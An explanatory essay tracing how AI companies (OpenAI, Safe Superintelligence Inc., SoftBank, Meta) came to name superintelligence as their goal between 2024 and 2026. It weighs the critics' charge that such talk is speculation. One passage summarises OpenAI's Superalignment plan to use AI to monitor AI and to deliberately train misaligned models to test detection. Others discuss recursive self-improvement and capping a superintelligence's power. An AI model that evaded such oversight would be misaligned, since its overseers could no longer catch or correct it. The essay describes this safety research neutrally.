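# The return of superintelligence as an explicit industry goal, 2024 to 2026

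## What superintelligence means, and why critics called it speculation

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, from scientific research to persuasion. For decades the idea appeared mainly in science fiction and a small body of work in philosophy and computer science. Between 2024 and 2026, AI companies began to name it as their goal, public figures called for its prohibition, and the US government adopted the word for its own purposes. Critics had said for years that talk of superintelligence was idle speculation. How much of that criticism still applies now that companies have made it their goal depends on what the word means and what the critics claimed. Most of the sources on both questions were published by the end of 2023.

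### Superintelligence, AGI and recursive self-improvement

Discussions of superintelligence usually start with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good. The article defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that people would never need to invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine.

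The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word "superintelligence" its current sense. His paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including general wisdom and social skills. His later definition, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Nick Bostrom*, is an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The earlier definition is stricter because it compares the machine with the best people rather than with people in general. Neither definition mentions consciousness, emotion or malice, and the 1998 paper leaves open what the intellect runs on.

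In *Superintelligent* (2016), a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, Yudkowsky graded machine performance within a single domain as subhuman, par-human, weakly superhuman (better than everyone most of the time), strongly superhuman (better than everyone by a wide margin) or optimal. The scale includes "optimal" because in games like tic-tac-toe, even a perfect player cannot force a win against a careful human. A superintelligence needs one of the top two grades in every cognitive domain. Chess programs have beaten every human player for years, but they are nowhere near superintelligence because they fail in every domain except chess.

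Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that roughly matches humans across most cognitive tasks, and people usually place it before superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, explained in its July 2023 newsletter that AGI is about breadth of performance. A system could have that breadth and still be no better than a competent person at anything. Company definitions make the distinction somewhat less clear. OpenAI's charter, as Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* quotes it, describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition requires more than matching humans, but it covers only paid work rather than thinking in general. Because paid work includes AI research, a system that met the definition might be able to improve on itself.

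That possibility is called recursive self-improvement. AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. Bostrom laid out the steps in Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009). An easily modifiable "seed AI" creates a smarter version of itself, which does the same, and each cycle runs faster than the one before, until the process reaches "radical superintelligence" within weeks or even hours. Bostrom presented this as one type of scenario and allowed for a more gradual transition involving many systems.

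An intelligence explosion over a few hours is a far more demanding hypothesis than superintelligence. Suppose each generation of AI takes a year to produce the next. If capability doubles each time (2, 4, 8, 16), growth is exponential. If it squares each time (2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536), growth is much faster than exponential, but capability is still finite at every date. For the curve to go vertical at a fixed date, infinitely many generations have to fit in before it, so they must shorten quickly enough for their lengths to have a finite sum. Generations of one year, six months, three months and so on would do it, since they total two years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) makes the general point that a vertical curve requires the time per generation to approach zero rapidly, and is harder to get than recent models borrowed from economics imply. Superintelligence might also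 come from a slower loop, or from researchers working without one.

### How the word came back

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) was a bestseller and did much to popularise the term. Bill Gates recommended it, as did Elon Musk, who later co-founded OpenAI. Brundage (2015) reviewed it for the journal *Futures* and called it a must-read for anyone interested in humanity's long-term future. Eight years later, OpenAI thanked Miles Brundage in the acknowledgements of its text on superintelligence. Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, made an AI ethics board a condition of selling the company to Google, according to Splinter's *The case against killer robots* (2015).

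Musk and Gates were recommending a book about dangers, and Hassabis was talking about using a powerful technology responsibly, so it would be a stretch to call any of this a company goal. In the years that followed, the companies used the term AGI, as OpenAI did in its 2018 charter. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Timnit Gebru's research institute DAIR, introduces a later paper in which Gebru, a computer scientist, and the philosopher Émile Torres set out to explain why AGI became the dominant goal. The "return" is therefore of a subject that founders had discussed early on, and a company went further than those discussions when it wrote that it was building superintelligence.

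In *Governance of superintelligence*, published by OpenAI on 22 May 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever described superintelligence as "future AI systems dramatically more capable than even AGI". They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. This is a bit weaker than Bostrom's "practically every field". The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* noted at the time that the post did not define the term further.

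The three proposed that the leading developers coordinate, either through a joint project under major governments or by agreeing to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year. They wanted an international body, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to inspect and audit any effort above a certain level of capability or computing power. They also called for research on how to make a superintelligence safe, which they described as an open question.

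Then they gave two reasons why OpenAI was building the technology at all. They said it would lead to a much better world, and that stopping it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult", because costs fall every year, more actors join, and superintelligence is "inherently part of the technological path we are on". The Decoder took the post to mean that superintelligence was OpenAI's real goal. That seems right, but the second reason is an odd one to give for a goal, because it implies that superintelligence will arrive whether or not OpenAI builds it. At a conference that month, Brockman urged people to look past general intelligence to "what we call super intelligence", according to Goldman Sachs' *OpenAI co-founder says international cooperation is needed as we move toward 'superintelligence'* (2023).

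Six weeks later, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team under Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out, within four years, how to ensure that AI much smarter than people follows human intent. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured to date. It wrote that superintelligence "could arrive this decade", and explained in a footnote that it used the term "rather than AGI to stress a much higher capability level".

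Developers were aligning their models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's outputs and training favours the ones they approve of. People cannot reliably judge the work of something much smarter than they are, so OpenAI expected the method to fail at that level. It planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and then run it at scale. OpenAI would use AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems, automate the search for bad behaviour and suspicious internals, and deliberately train misaligned models to find out whether its tests caught them.

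The team's job was to control superintelligence, not to build it. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that it never received anything close to the promised 20% of computing resources. Nobody had told the team how to calculate the figure, which could have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or a percent or two at first and most of it at the end. By the end of 2023, OpenAI had publicly said that it was building superintelligence and had made a safety pledge that it was not keeping. Safe Superintelligence Inc. followed in June 2024.

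### The four claims in the speculation charge

People who dismiss superintelligence as speculation are making at least one of these claims, and often several together:

- The coherence claim: "superintelligence" has no clear meaning, because intelligence is not one quantity.
- The feasibility claim: nobody can build superintelligence, or not in any period worth planning for.
- The relevance claim: nobody is building superintelligence, so discussing it has no practical bearing.
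- The motive claim: talk of superintelligence serves those who sell AI, or draws attention from present harms.

A perpetual-motion machine shows how one of these criticisms can be right when another is wrong. The concept of a device that does useful work forever with no source of energy is clear, but physics rules it out. Inventors have tried to build one anyway. News that an inventor has rented a workshop would disprove the claim that nobody is trying, but it wouldn't show whether the machine will work or whether the inventor is a crank or a swindler.

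The technology writer Kevin Kelly wrote in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that "intelligence is not a single dimension, so 'smarter than humans' is a meaningless concept." Kelly suggested trying to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence, which nobody has a measurement to do. A squirrel remembers where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could, but is less intelligent in other ways. On this view, minds differ in kind, and the idea of a ladder with superintelligence on a rung above humans is left over from before Darwin.

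Kelly is probably right that intelligence is not a single ladder, but Bostrom's definition does not need it to be one. If system A beats person B on every dimension, A is ahead whatever weight each dimension gets. A squirrel and a human cannot be ranked this way because each wins on some dimension. Kelly's answer to the "every dimension" case is that "no one entity will do all we do better", just as no single machine outdoes an average person at every physical task. That prediction could not be true or false if the concept were meaningless, so Kelly has moved from disputing whether superintelligence is a coherent idea to disputing whether it is feasible.

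Only one part of the coherence claim survives. "Nearly all" tasks is vague, so a system that is far ahead on most of them and hopeless at a few is hard to classify. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, argued that Kelly was unconvincing. It took a fairly moderate position, that no singularity would come soon but machines would almost certainly surpass human intelligence eventually, quite possibly within the lifetimes of people now living. In 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's view that AI is a "normal" general-purpose technology, like electricity, became the more developed case against the concept of superintelligence.

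Kelly also doubted that superintelligence was feasible. He argued that every other physical quantity has limits, so there is no reason to assume that the limit of intelligence lies far above us. He added that thinking alone does not cure cancer, because someone has to run the experiments. François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, disputed the proposed mechanism, an intelligence explosion. The summary of his essay on his own site attributes the idea to "a profound misunderstanding of both the nature of intelligence" and how self-improving systems behave. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who coined the term "seed AI" in 1998, replied to the essay almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

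Chollet had written that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence", and cited the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Human intelligence, on this account, is specialised in the problem of being human, as an octopus's is in being an octopus. Yudkowsky answered with coin flips. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a predictor that has seen $M$ heads and $N$ tails gives the next flip a probability of heads equal to

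$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

so that after four heads and no tails it puts tails at 1/6. If every possible sequence of flips were equally likely, this rule would do no better than guessing, and neither would anything else: a thousand heads in a row would be no reason to expect another. That is the world of the theorem. The world people live in has patterns, and there some predictors are plainly more general than others. A fixed rule of "73% heads" suits one kind of coin. Laplace's rule learns the bias of any coin within a couple of hundred flips. A person also notices that HTTHTTHTT repeats, where Laplace's rule only settles on one head in three.

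Yudkowsky wins this exchange, since the theorem would also forbid humans from being more general than octopuses, yet humans have walked on the Moon and octopuses have not. Chollet's other argument holds up better. People become intelligent within a culture, and children who grow up without one do not develop normally, so an intelligent machine might not get far without the equivalent of a civilisation around it. Yudkowsky pointed to Go, where human masters learn from centuries of accumulated play and DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero surpassed them after three days of playing against itself. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and in 2017 it was unclear how far the result would generalise. Yudkowsky said at the outset that his reply assessed Chollet's arguments and did not present the full case for an intelligence explosion. Chollet's critique was also limited in scope, since it addressed the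 explosion, which is one route to superintelligence.

The feasibility claim is also partly about timing, and in 2023 the record on timing favoured the critics. Good had thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. *I. J. Good*, an entry on Boys Who Cried AI, a site that logs such predictions, marks that forecast as closed and wrong.

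The best-known version of the relevance claim also rested mostly on timing. Early in 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, told Splinter that the reason for not working on "preventing AI from turning evil" was the same as for not working on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". Ng saw no realistic path from the software of the time to an evil AI, and put the danger hundreds or perhaps thousands of years away. Ng pointed out that translation programs had by then been trained on nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world and were still much worse than people who had read a fraction of it. Human-level AI, in Ng's view, would need significantly different algorithms.

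*The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that Ng used the image again on stage in March 2016. Ng also used it in a written answer that mentions superintelligence by name, *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*: "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" Much of this criticism is aimed at evil or sentient machines, which Bostrom's definition does not require. The comparison also assumes that the problem would build up slowly and visibly after the landing, which anyone who took Good's intelligence explosion seriously would deny. Still, Ng's point about priorities was reasonable for someone who believed superintelligence was far off, though other people's plans could change that. By July 2023 a leading company had said superintelligence could arrive within the decade.

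Ng also made a version of the motive claim, saying in Stanford's *Andrew Ng: Why AI Is the New Electricity* that "evil AI" hype was helping to whitewash a more serious problem, the effect of AI on society. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made the accusation at length in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (*Scientific American*, August 2023). They charged that corporate laboratories "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios" while their products were already contributing to wrongful arrests, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft. Gebru and Torres similarly argued that the builders of AGI use the language of safety to escape accountability. Bender still held this view in January 2026, when Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* quoted her as saying that companies use "AI"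 to mean "venture capitalists, please give us money."

OpenAI's "Governance of superintelligence" partly supports these critics. It asked for inspections and audits of future superintelligence, but said that the risks of existing systems seemed comparable to those of other internet technologies and that models below a high capability threshold should be free of licences and audits. In May 2023, that would have largely exempted the products OpenAI was selling. The post also said that developers must reduce the risks of current AI, and it asked for outside control over OpenAI's own most ambitious work, which would be a strange request if the talk were only marketing. A company's motives are hard to establish from the outside, and a claim it profits from may still be true.

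Critics made the same accusation against people who had no AI to sell. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their largest models. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* (2023) reported that Gebru, Bender and two others, who had together written a well-known critical paper on language models, responded on 31 March. In a passage quoted by Axbom (2023), they called the institute longtermist, meaning chiefly concerned with the far future, and said they were "dismayed" at how many computing professionals had signed. PC Gamer added that the Musk Foundation had given the institute about €3.5 million in 2021, more than any other listed donor. Calling for a pause in training is still a poor way to sell models, so against the institute the critics had to rely on the other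 part of their claim about motive, which concerned distraction. Two and a half years later the same institute organised the call to prohibit superintelligence.

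## June 2024 to early 2025: Safe Superintelligence Inc. and OpenAI's change of aim

OpenAI's Superalignment team had given itself four years but lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in mid-May 2024, and within days OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups, which it described as spreading the work across the company. Leike wrote that safety culture at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, which matches what people close to the team said about the 20% it had been promised.

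Sutskever had also been one of the board members who fired Altman in November 2023, a decision OpenAI reversed within a week. On 19 June 2024, about five weeks after leaving OpenAI, Sutskever announced a new company, Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI). Fortune (2024) reported that his co-founders were Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, a former AI executive at Apple.

### SSI's founding statement

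SSI's three founders wrote in their founding statement that superintelligence is "within reach". They called SSI the first "straight-shot" laboratory, with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". They said that product cycles would not distract it and that its business model would protect its work from short-term commercial pressure. They planned to treat safety and capability as technical problems to solve together, and to "advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead."

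The statement defines neither "superintelligence" nor "safe". It also gives no way to tell whether safety is ahead of capability, which is its only condition for going as fast as possible. A company could make such a promise checkable by publishing the tests each model must pass before the company trains a stronger one. SSI published no such tests and named no outside body to check its work, whereas OpenAI had at least asked for inspectors in its 2023 post on governance. SSI's founders also did not say when they expected to finish, who would be allowed to use the result, or what the business model was.

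Chirag Mehta, an analyst quoted in Constellation Research's *Safe Superintelligence Inc. launches*, doubted that the founders were clear about their milestones and suggested watching whom they hired and who funded them. At the launch, Sutskever would not discuss investors or amounts, according to The Information. Mehta also repeated a joke that SSI sounded like "OpenAI Original", after Coca-Cola Classic. The comparison is fair because OpenAI also started as a research laboratory with nothing to sell.

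### Three rounds of funding

SSI raised money quickly. Its *Updates* (2025) page records the first round. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gives the most careful public timeline of the later rounds in *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* and warns of invented figures on websites that profile start-ups.

| Date | Amount | Valuation | Investors named |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion | NFDG, Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, DST Global, SV Angel |
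| April 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion | Greenoaks (lead) |
| July 2026 | Undisclosed; reportedly $5 billion | Undisclosed | Nvidia |

These add up to about $8 billion, though Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) puts the total at $7 billion. NFDG is the investment partnership of Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, so some of the first billion came from a fund that one of SSI's founders helped run.

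Between the first two rounds the valuation rose more than sixfold, though SSI showed the public nothing in that time. Investors may have seen research that outsiders had not, or they may have been paying for Sutskever's record, which includes AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom. Either way, they had put $3 billion into a company whose only declared purpose was to build superintelligence, which made the relevance claim hard to maintain in its plain form. The motive claim is easier to defend, because SSI has no AI to sell but does sell shares, and the word "superintelligence" in its name is a large part of what the buyers are paying for.

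Gross left on 29 June 2025. Sutskever took over as chief executive, with Levy as president, and told staff and investors, "We have the compute, we have the team, and we know what to do." Calcalist reported that Meta hired Gross and Friedman after trying and failing to buy SSI earlier that year. Sutskever later gave much the same account, adding that Gross was the only person from SSI who went to Meta.

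### Sutskever's second thoughts

In November 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence. "Maybe," Sutskever said.

Sutskever still saw merit in staying out of the market, because competition forces a company into difficult trade-offs. But the work might take a long time, and he had come to put more weight on releasing AI in steps. People find it very hard to imagine a system much more powerful than the ones they use, and he thought even most AI researchers cannot do it. Seeing such a system at work helps much more than reading an essay about it. Patel added that aeroplanes and Linux became safer mostly because people used them, noticed the failures and fixed them, and that it is hard to name a technology that became safe mainly through thinking about it in advance. Sutskever replied that even a straight shot would involve a gradual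 release, and that the only question was what to release first.

This is a retreat from the founding statement, which presented the absence of products as an advantage for safety. It also leaves a problem that neither of them resolved. Learning from failures works when people survive them, and the usual worry about superintelligence is that the first bad failure might not be survivable.

Sutskever also explained what SSI means by "superintelligence", which is not quite what Bostrom means. SSI's version would be a mind that can learn to do every job, rather than one that already knows how. Sutskever compared it to "a superintelligent 15-year-old that's very eager to go", which people would send off to learn programming or medicine. On its first day it would not outperform the best surgeons, so it would not yet be a superintelligence in the usual sense, though it might become one fast. Patel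 pointed out that copies of the system could learn thousands of occupations at once and then pool what they had learned, which people cannot do. The result would be functionally superintelligent even if the system never improved its own software. Sutskever thought a wide release could bring very rapid economic growth, but found it hard to say how rapid, since the world is big and much of it moves slowly.

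The case that anyone can build this rests on how people learn. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours, with far less data than a machine needs. Evolution might explain that, because our ancestors needed good eyesight and coordination for millions of years and passed them on to us. It explains much less about mathematics or programming, which are too recent. Since people learn those efficiently too, Sutskever inferred that the human brain uses some better general method of learning, and that machines could use it as well. One possible obstacle is that neurons may do more computation than researchers think, in which case matching the brain would take more computing power. The argument is a decent reply to the strongest form of the feasibility claim, but it supports only human-level learning. Going beyond that depends on what Patel said about copies.

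Sutskever conceded more to the sceptics on timing. He said that current methods would "go some distance and then peter out", and that nobody yet knew how to build a system that learns as well as a person and then becomes superhuman. He forecast that such a system would arrive in 5 to 20 years, or roughly 2030 to 2045. Four months earlier he had told investors that SSI knew what to do. Perhaps he meant that it knew which research to pursue. In the interview, he said the company planned to investigate some promising ideas about generalisation, meaning how well a system copes with situations unlike those it trained on, and find out whether they were right.

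Sutskever also came closer to defining "safe" when he proposed an AI "robustly aligned to care about sentient life". He thought this might be easier to build than one that cares only about humans, because the AI would itself be sentient and could model others as it models itself. Patel objected that most sentient beings would then eventually be AIs, perhaps trillions of them, so a system that cared about all of them equally might not leave people in control of much. Sutskever conceded that it might not be the best criterion. He also said it would help to cap the power of the most powerful superintelligence, though he didn't know how to do it. A year later, Altman and Brockman were asking AI laboratories to agree on limits of that kind, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

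### SSI at the end of 2026

Patel had told Sutskever that OpenAI was spending perhaps $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had ever raised. Sutskever answered that larger companies use much of their computing power to serve customers and divide the rest among many projects. He also said that new ideas don't need the biggest computer, and that scale matters later, once an idea has worked. AlexNet used two graphics processors, and the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used no more than 64 in any experiment.

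On 27 July 2026 NVIDIA (2026) announced an investment in SSI and a partnership to increase SSI's computing power by an order of magnitude. SSI expected to reach that level within twelve months, and wrote in a post quoted by Dina (2026), "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling."

Nvidia said that it had entered the partnership after getting rare access to SSI's research. This is the closest thing to outside evidence about what SSI has, but it is weak because Nvidia has a commercial interest in SSI. Nvidia makes the processors that SSI needs, and Globes expected much of the money to return to Nvidia as orders.

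A month later Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides has invested in SSI, said the company was about to launch its first model. Globes reported speculation that the model could update its own weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, while reading a document. Existing models keep new information only for the length of a conversation. FutureSearch (2026) found that, as of 14 November 2026, SSI had released no model, product, paper or public demonstration in 29 months, and gave it a 5% chance of releasing any of these before the end of the year.

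By then the company had around 50 employees. It has kept its promise to avoid product cycles, the one part of its founding statement that outsiders can check. They cannot tell whether safety has stayed ahead of capability, because they have not seen the company's work on either.

### OpenAI's wording, September 2024 to December 2025

On 23 September 2024, three months after SSI's launch, Altman published an essay, "The Intelligence Age", on a personal website. Altman wrote that "it is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days" (quoted in Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*). Altman allowed that it might take longer but was confident of reaching it. Siegler noticed that the essay never mentions AGI.

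VentureBeat calculated that a thousand days is about 2.7 years, but Altman's "a few thousand" must mean at least two thousand. Counting from September 2024, two thousand days end in March 2030, three thousand in December 2032 and five thousand in mid-2038. This forecast was no bolder than OpenAI's 2023 statement that superintelligence could arrive before 2030, but Altman had now given a rough number, in an essay that many people read as company policy.

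In December 2024, Altman played down OpenAI's older goal of AGI. In remarks quoted by TIME, he said OpenAI would reach AGI sooner than most people expected "and it will matter much less", and that a long continuation would follow from AGI to superintelligence. He made the change of aim explicit in his January 2025 essay "Reflections", writing that OpenAI was now confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" and had begun to "turn our aim beyond that, to superintelligence in the true sense".

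Altman did not say what the true sense was. The sentence is also odd because OpenAI had already given its reasons for building superintelligence in its 2023 documents. The most likely explanation is that in 2023 superintelligence was the stage after the one OpenAI was working on, and that by 2025 Altman thought reaching AGI was mostly a matter of carrying out a known plan. If so, OpenAI's aim had changed less than the wording suggests.

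The new wording did not replace the old. In February 2025 Altman (2025) opened another essay, "Three Observations", with the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, while calling AGI "a weakly defined term". "Three Observations" describes agents that could eventually do most of what a software engineer with a few years' experience does, on tasks of up to a couple of days. They would need a lot of supervision and would not have the biggest new ideas. A company could make a great deal of money from such agents without ever building a superintelligence.

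Altman went furthest in *The Gentle Singularity*, published on 10 June 2025, where he wrote of OpenAI, "before anything else, we are a superintelligence research company." He said that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence" and that the takeoff had started. He expected systems that could produce novel insights to arrive in 2026, and thought robots that could do real-world tasks might arrive in 2027. He also expected intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. The essay gives no date for superintelligence.

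Altman's proposed mechanism was AI that speeds up AI research. He argued that progress would be very different if researchers could do ten years' work in a year, or in a month. He said that people using AI tools to build better AI is not the same as a system rewriting its own code, though he called it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". That is a reasonable description, but whether the process ever develops into full recursive self-improvement depends on how much of the research AI can take over, and on how much the need for experiments and computing power slows the rest.

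The essay also says that developers should first solve alignment, so that they can "robustly guarantee" that AI systems pursue what people collectively want over the long term, and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. OpenAI had created a team to work on alignment two years before and closed it after ten months. This time Altman gave no deadline for solving alignment, and did not say that OpenAI would stop if it failed to solve it.

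OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), an essay published for the company's tenth anniversary that December, still had a subtitle about "the path toward AGI". The company's formal mission was about AGI even though its chief executive's essays were about superintelligence.

### SoftBank's stated purpose, and the money

Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, made the most extravagant statements of the period. On 21 June 2024, two days after SSI's launch, he told SoftBank's shareholders that the company had been founded, and he had been born, to bring about artificial superintelligence. He defined it as AI ten thousand times smarter than people and expected it within ten years. In October, at an investment conference in Riyadh, he estimated that it would take $9 trillion of investment, 200 million chips and 400 gigawatts of power.

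Kelly's objection works much better against Son than against Bostrom. Nobody has a unit of intelligence, so Son's figure of a machine ten thousand times smarter than people can't yet be right or wrong.

In the autumn of 2024 SoftBank invested about $500 million in OpenAI, the company Son thought would reach superintelligence. That was about 1/18,000 of the $9 trillion. In March 2025 it agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion. In September 2025 NVIDIA (2025) announced a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI built at least 10 gigawatts of data centres. The letter set out a plan, and most of the money would be invested only if the data centres were built.

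It is also hard to say how much of OpenAI's money went towards superintelligence, because the same data centres train new models and run ChatGPT, and Altman gave both as reasons for building more. An investor who thought superintelligence was nonsense could still have bought into OpenAI for ChatGPT. SSI had no such product, so the $3 billion it had raised by the end of 2025 is better evidence of belief in the goal than the much larger sums invested in OpenAI.

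## Summer and autumn 2025: Meta, Microsoft and Alibaba adopt the goal

Unlike OpenAI and SSI, which depended on investors, Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, could pay for much of its AI programme out of advertising. According to Meta (2025), adverts brought in $46.6 billion in the second quarter of 2025, or 98% of its revenue. Meta released its Llama language models free of charge and said that more than a billion people a month used its AI products. But many observers thought it was behind OpenAI and Google, as O'Brien (2025) noted in *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale*. In April Meta had previewed its largest model, Llama 4 Behemoth, describing it as one of the smartest in the world, but by mid-June it had not released the model.

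### Meta Superintelligence Labs

On 12 June 2025 Meta announced that it was investing $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that hires people to prepare training data and test models for AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The deal valued Scale at more than $29 billion. Meta received 49% of the shares but no voting rights, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, would join Meta "to work on our superintelligence efforts", according to a Meta statement quoted in RTÉ's *Meta poaches 28-year-old Scale AI CEO after taking multibillion dollar stake*.

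On 30 June, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told staff the rest of the plan in a memo reprinted in Windows Central's *Mark Zuckerberg announces Meta Superintelligence Labs*. He merged Meta's foundation-model teams, its AI product teams and its long-standing research laboratory, FAIR, into one organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and added a new laboratory to develop the next generation of models. Wang became chief AI officer and head of the organisation. Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross's partner in the investment firm NFDG, joined to lead it with Wang and took charge of products and applied research.

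The memo lists 11 other recruits. Seven had worked on OpenAI's models, and most of the rest came from Google DeepMind or Anthropic. One of them, Shengjia Zhao, a co-creator of ChatGPT, was chief scientist of the new laboratory by the end of July. *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet* (Goldman, 2025) mentioned rumours of $100 million pay offers. A month later, VentureBeat described packages worth several hundred million dollars and one reportedly worth a billion. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said it felt as if someone had broken into the company's home.

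Most of these people had made their names building large language models. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist and a co-founder of FAIR, doubted that such models could reason or plan except in a very superficial way, though he shared Meta's goal. O'Brien reported that at a conference in Paris that June, LeCun dodged a question about the Scale deal but said his team's plan had "always been to reach human intelligence and go beyond it."

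Meta's capital spending was $17 billion in the second quarter, mostly on servers, data centres and networks. It expected to spend $66 billion to $72 billion in 2025, about $30 billion more than the year before, and to increase spending by a similar amount in 2026, which would bring the total to roughly $100 billion. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), Zuckerberg told investors that a data-centre cluster called Prometheus, with more than a gigawatt of power, would open in 2026. Another, Hyperion, could grow to five gigawatts over several years.

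Meta would have spent much of this money without any talk of superintelligence. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, said on the same call that the data centres also rank adverts and choose what people see on Facebook and Instagram. Meta was designing them so that it could move capacity from one use to another, she said. She did not expect generative AI to bring in meaningful revenue in 2025 or 2026, but she said the main reason spending would rise in 2026 was to add capacity for training generative models. The increase is therefore better evidence of what Meta wanted than the total is.

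### "Personal superintelligence"

Zuckerberg published a short public letter, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, on 30 July 2025. He wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight", where his June memo had "coming into sight", but he did not define it. On the results call that afternoon, he defined it for investors as "AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way". This is broader than Bostrom's "virtually all domains" because it allows no exceptions, but it does not specify which humans the AI must surpass or by how much. A few minutes later he referred to "really strong AI or Superintelligence or whatever you want to call it".

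Zuckerberg opened the letter by claiming that Meta had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves" and that the improvement was "slow for now, but undeniable." He gave no example, so the claim was hard to check. Futurism complained that without specifics nobody could tell how revolutionary the progress was, and pointed out that researchers had already shown self-improvement in limited domains in 2023.

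On the call, Zuckerberg gave the example of teams at Meta that had adapted Llama 4 to build autonomous agents, which helped improve the Facebook algorithm to raise quality and engagement. He called this profound, but said it was happening in low volume and he wasn't sure it had contributed much to the quarter's earnings.

That is AI improving software, but it is not yet recursive self-improvement, because the agent may keep improving the Facebook feed without getting any better at the job itself. Zuckerberg may have had other examples, since he also told investors that self-improvement was a very important area of Meta's research and that he did not want to go into detail.

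His reason for that research is a good one, because a system meant to be fundamentally smarter than people can't get there by learning only from people and so needs some way to improve itself. A system that practises on its own also needs some way to tell whether it has improved. AlphaGo Zero improved itself at Go, where the rules determine who has won. The letter, however, promises a superintelligence that will help its owner "be a better friend" and become the person they aspire to be, and nobody has a scoring rule for either.

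Zuckerberg then contrasted Meta with others in the industry, whom he did not name. He wrote that they believed superintelligence should be "directed centrally towards automating all valuable work", after which humanity would "live on a dole of its output." Meta would instead give everyone a superintelligence of their own, to use for whatever they valued. The phrase about automating work resembles the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, but the contrast does not describe OpenAI fairly, because Altman had written seven weeks earlier that superintelligence should be cheap and widely available. Zuckerberg repeated a version of the contrast in a much longer letter in 2026, which PPC Land analysed.

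It is also a contrast between uses of the same technology. AI that surpasses people in every way could do all valuable work, whatever Meta hoped its customers would do with it, and those customers would include employers. Zuckerberg told investors the same day that he expected every business to have its own AI soon, much as it has an email address, and Meta was testing such agents in several countries.

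The letter argues from history that people would be fine. Two hundred years ago 90% of people were farmers, and as machines took over the work, people moved into science, culture and leisure. But they could move because they still did other things better than machines, and on Meta's own definition of superintelligence no such things would be left. People might still prefer a human teacher or musician, and they would still have hobbies, but they would need an income, and the letter mocks the dole without proposing another source.

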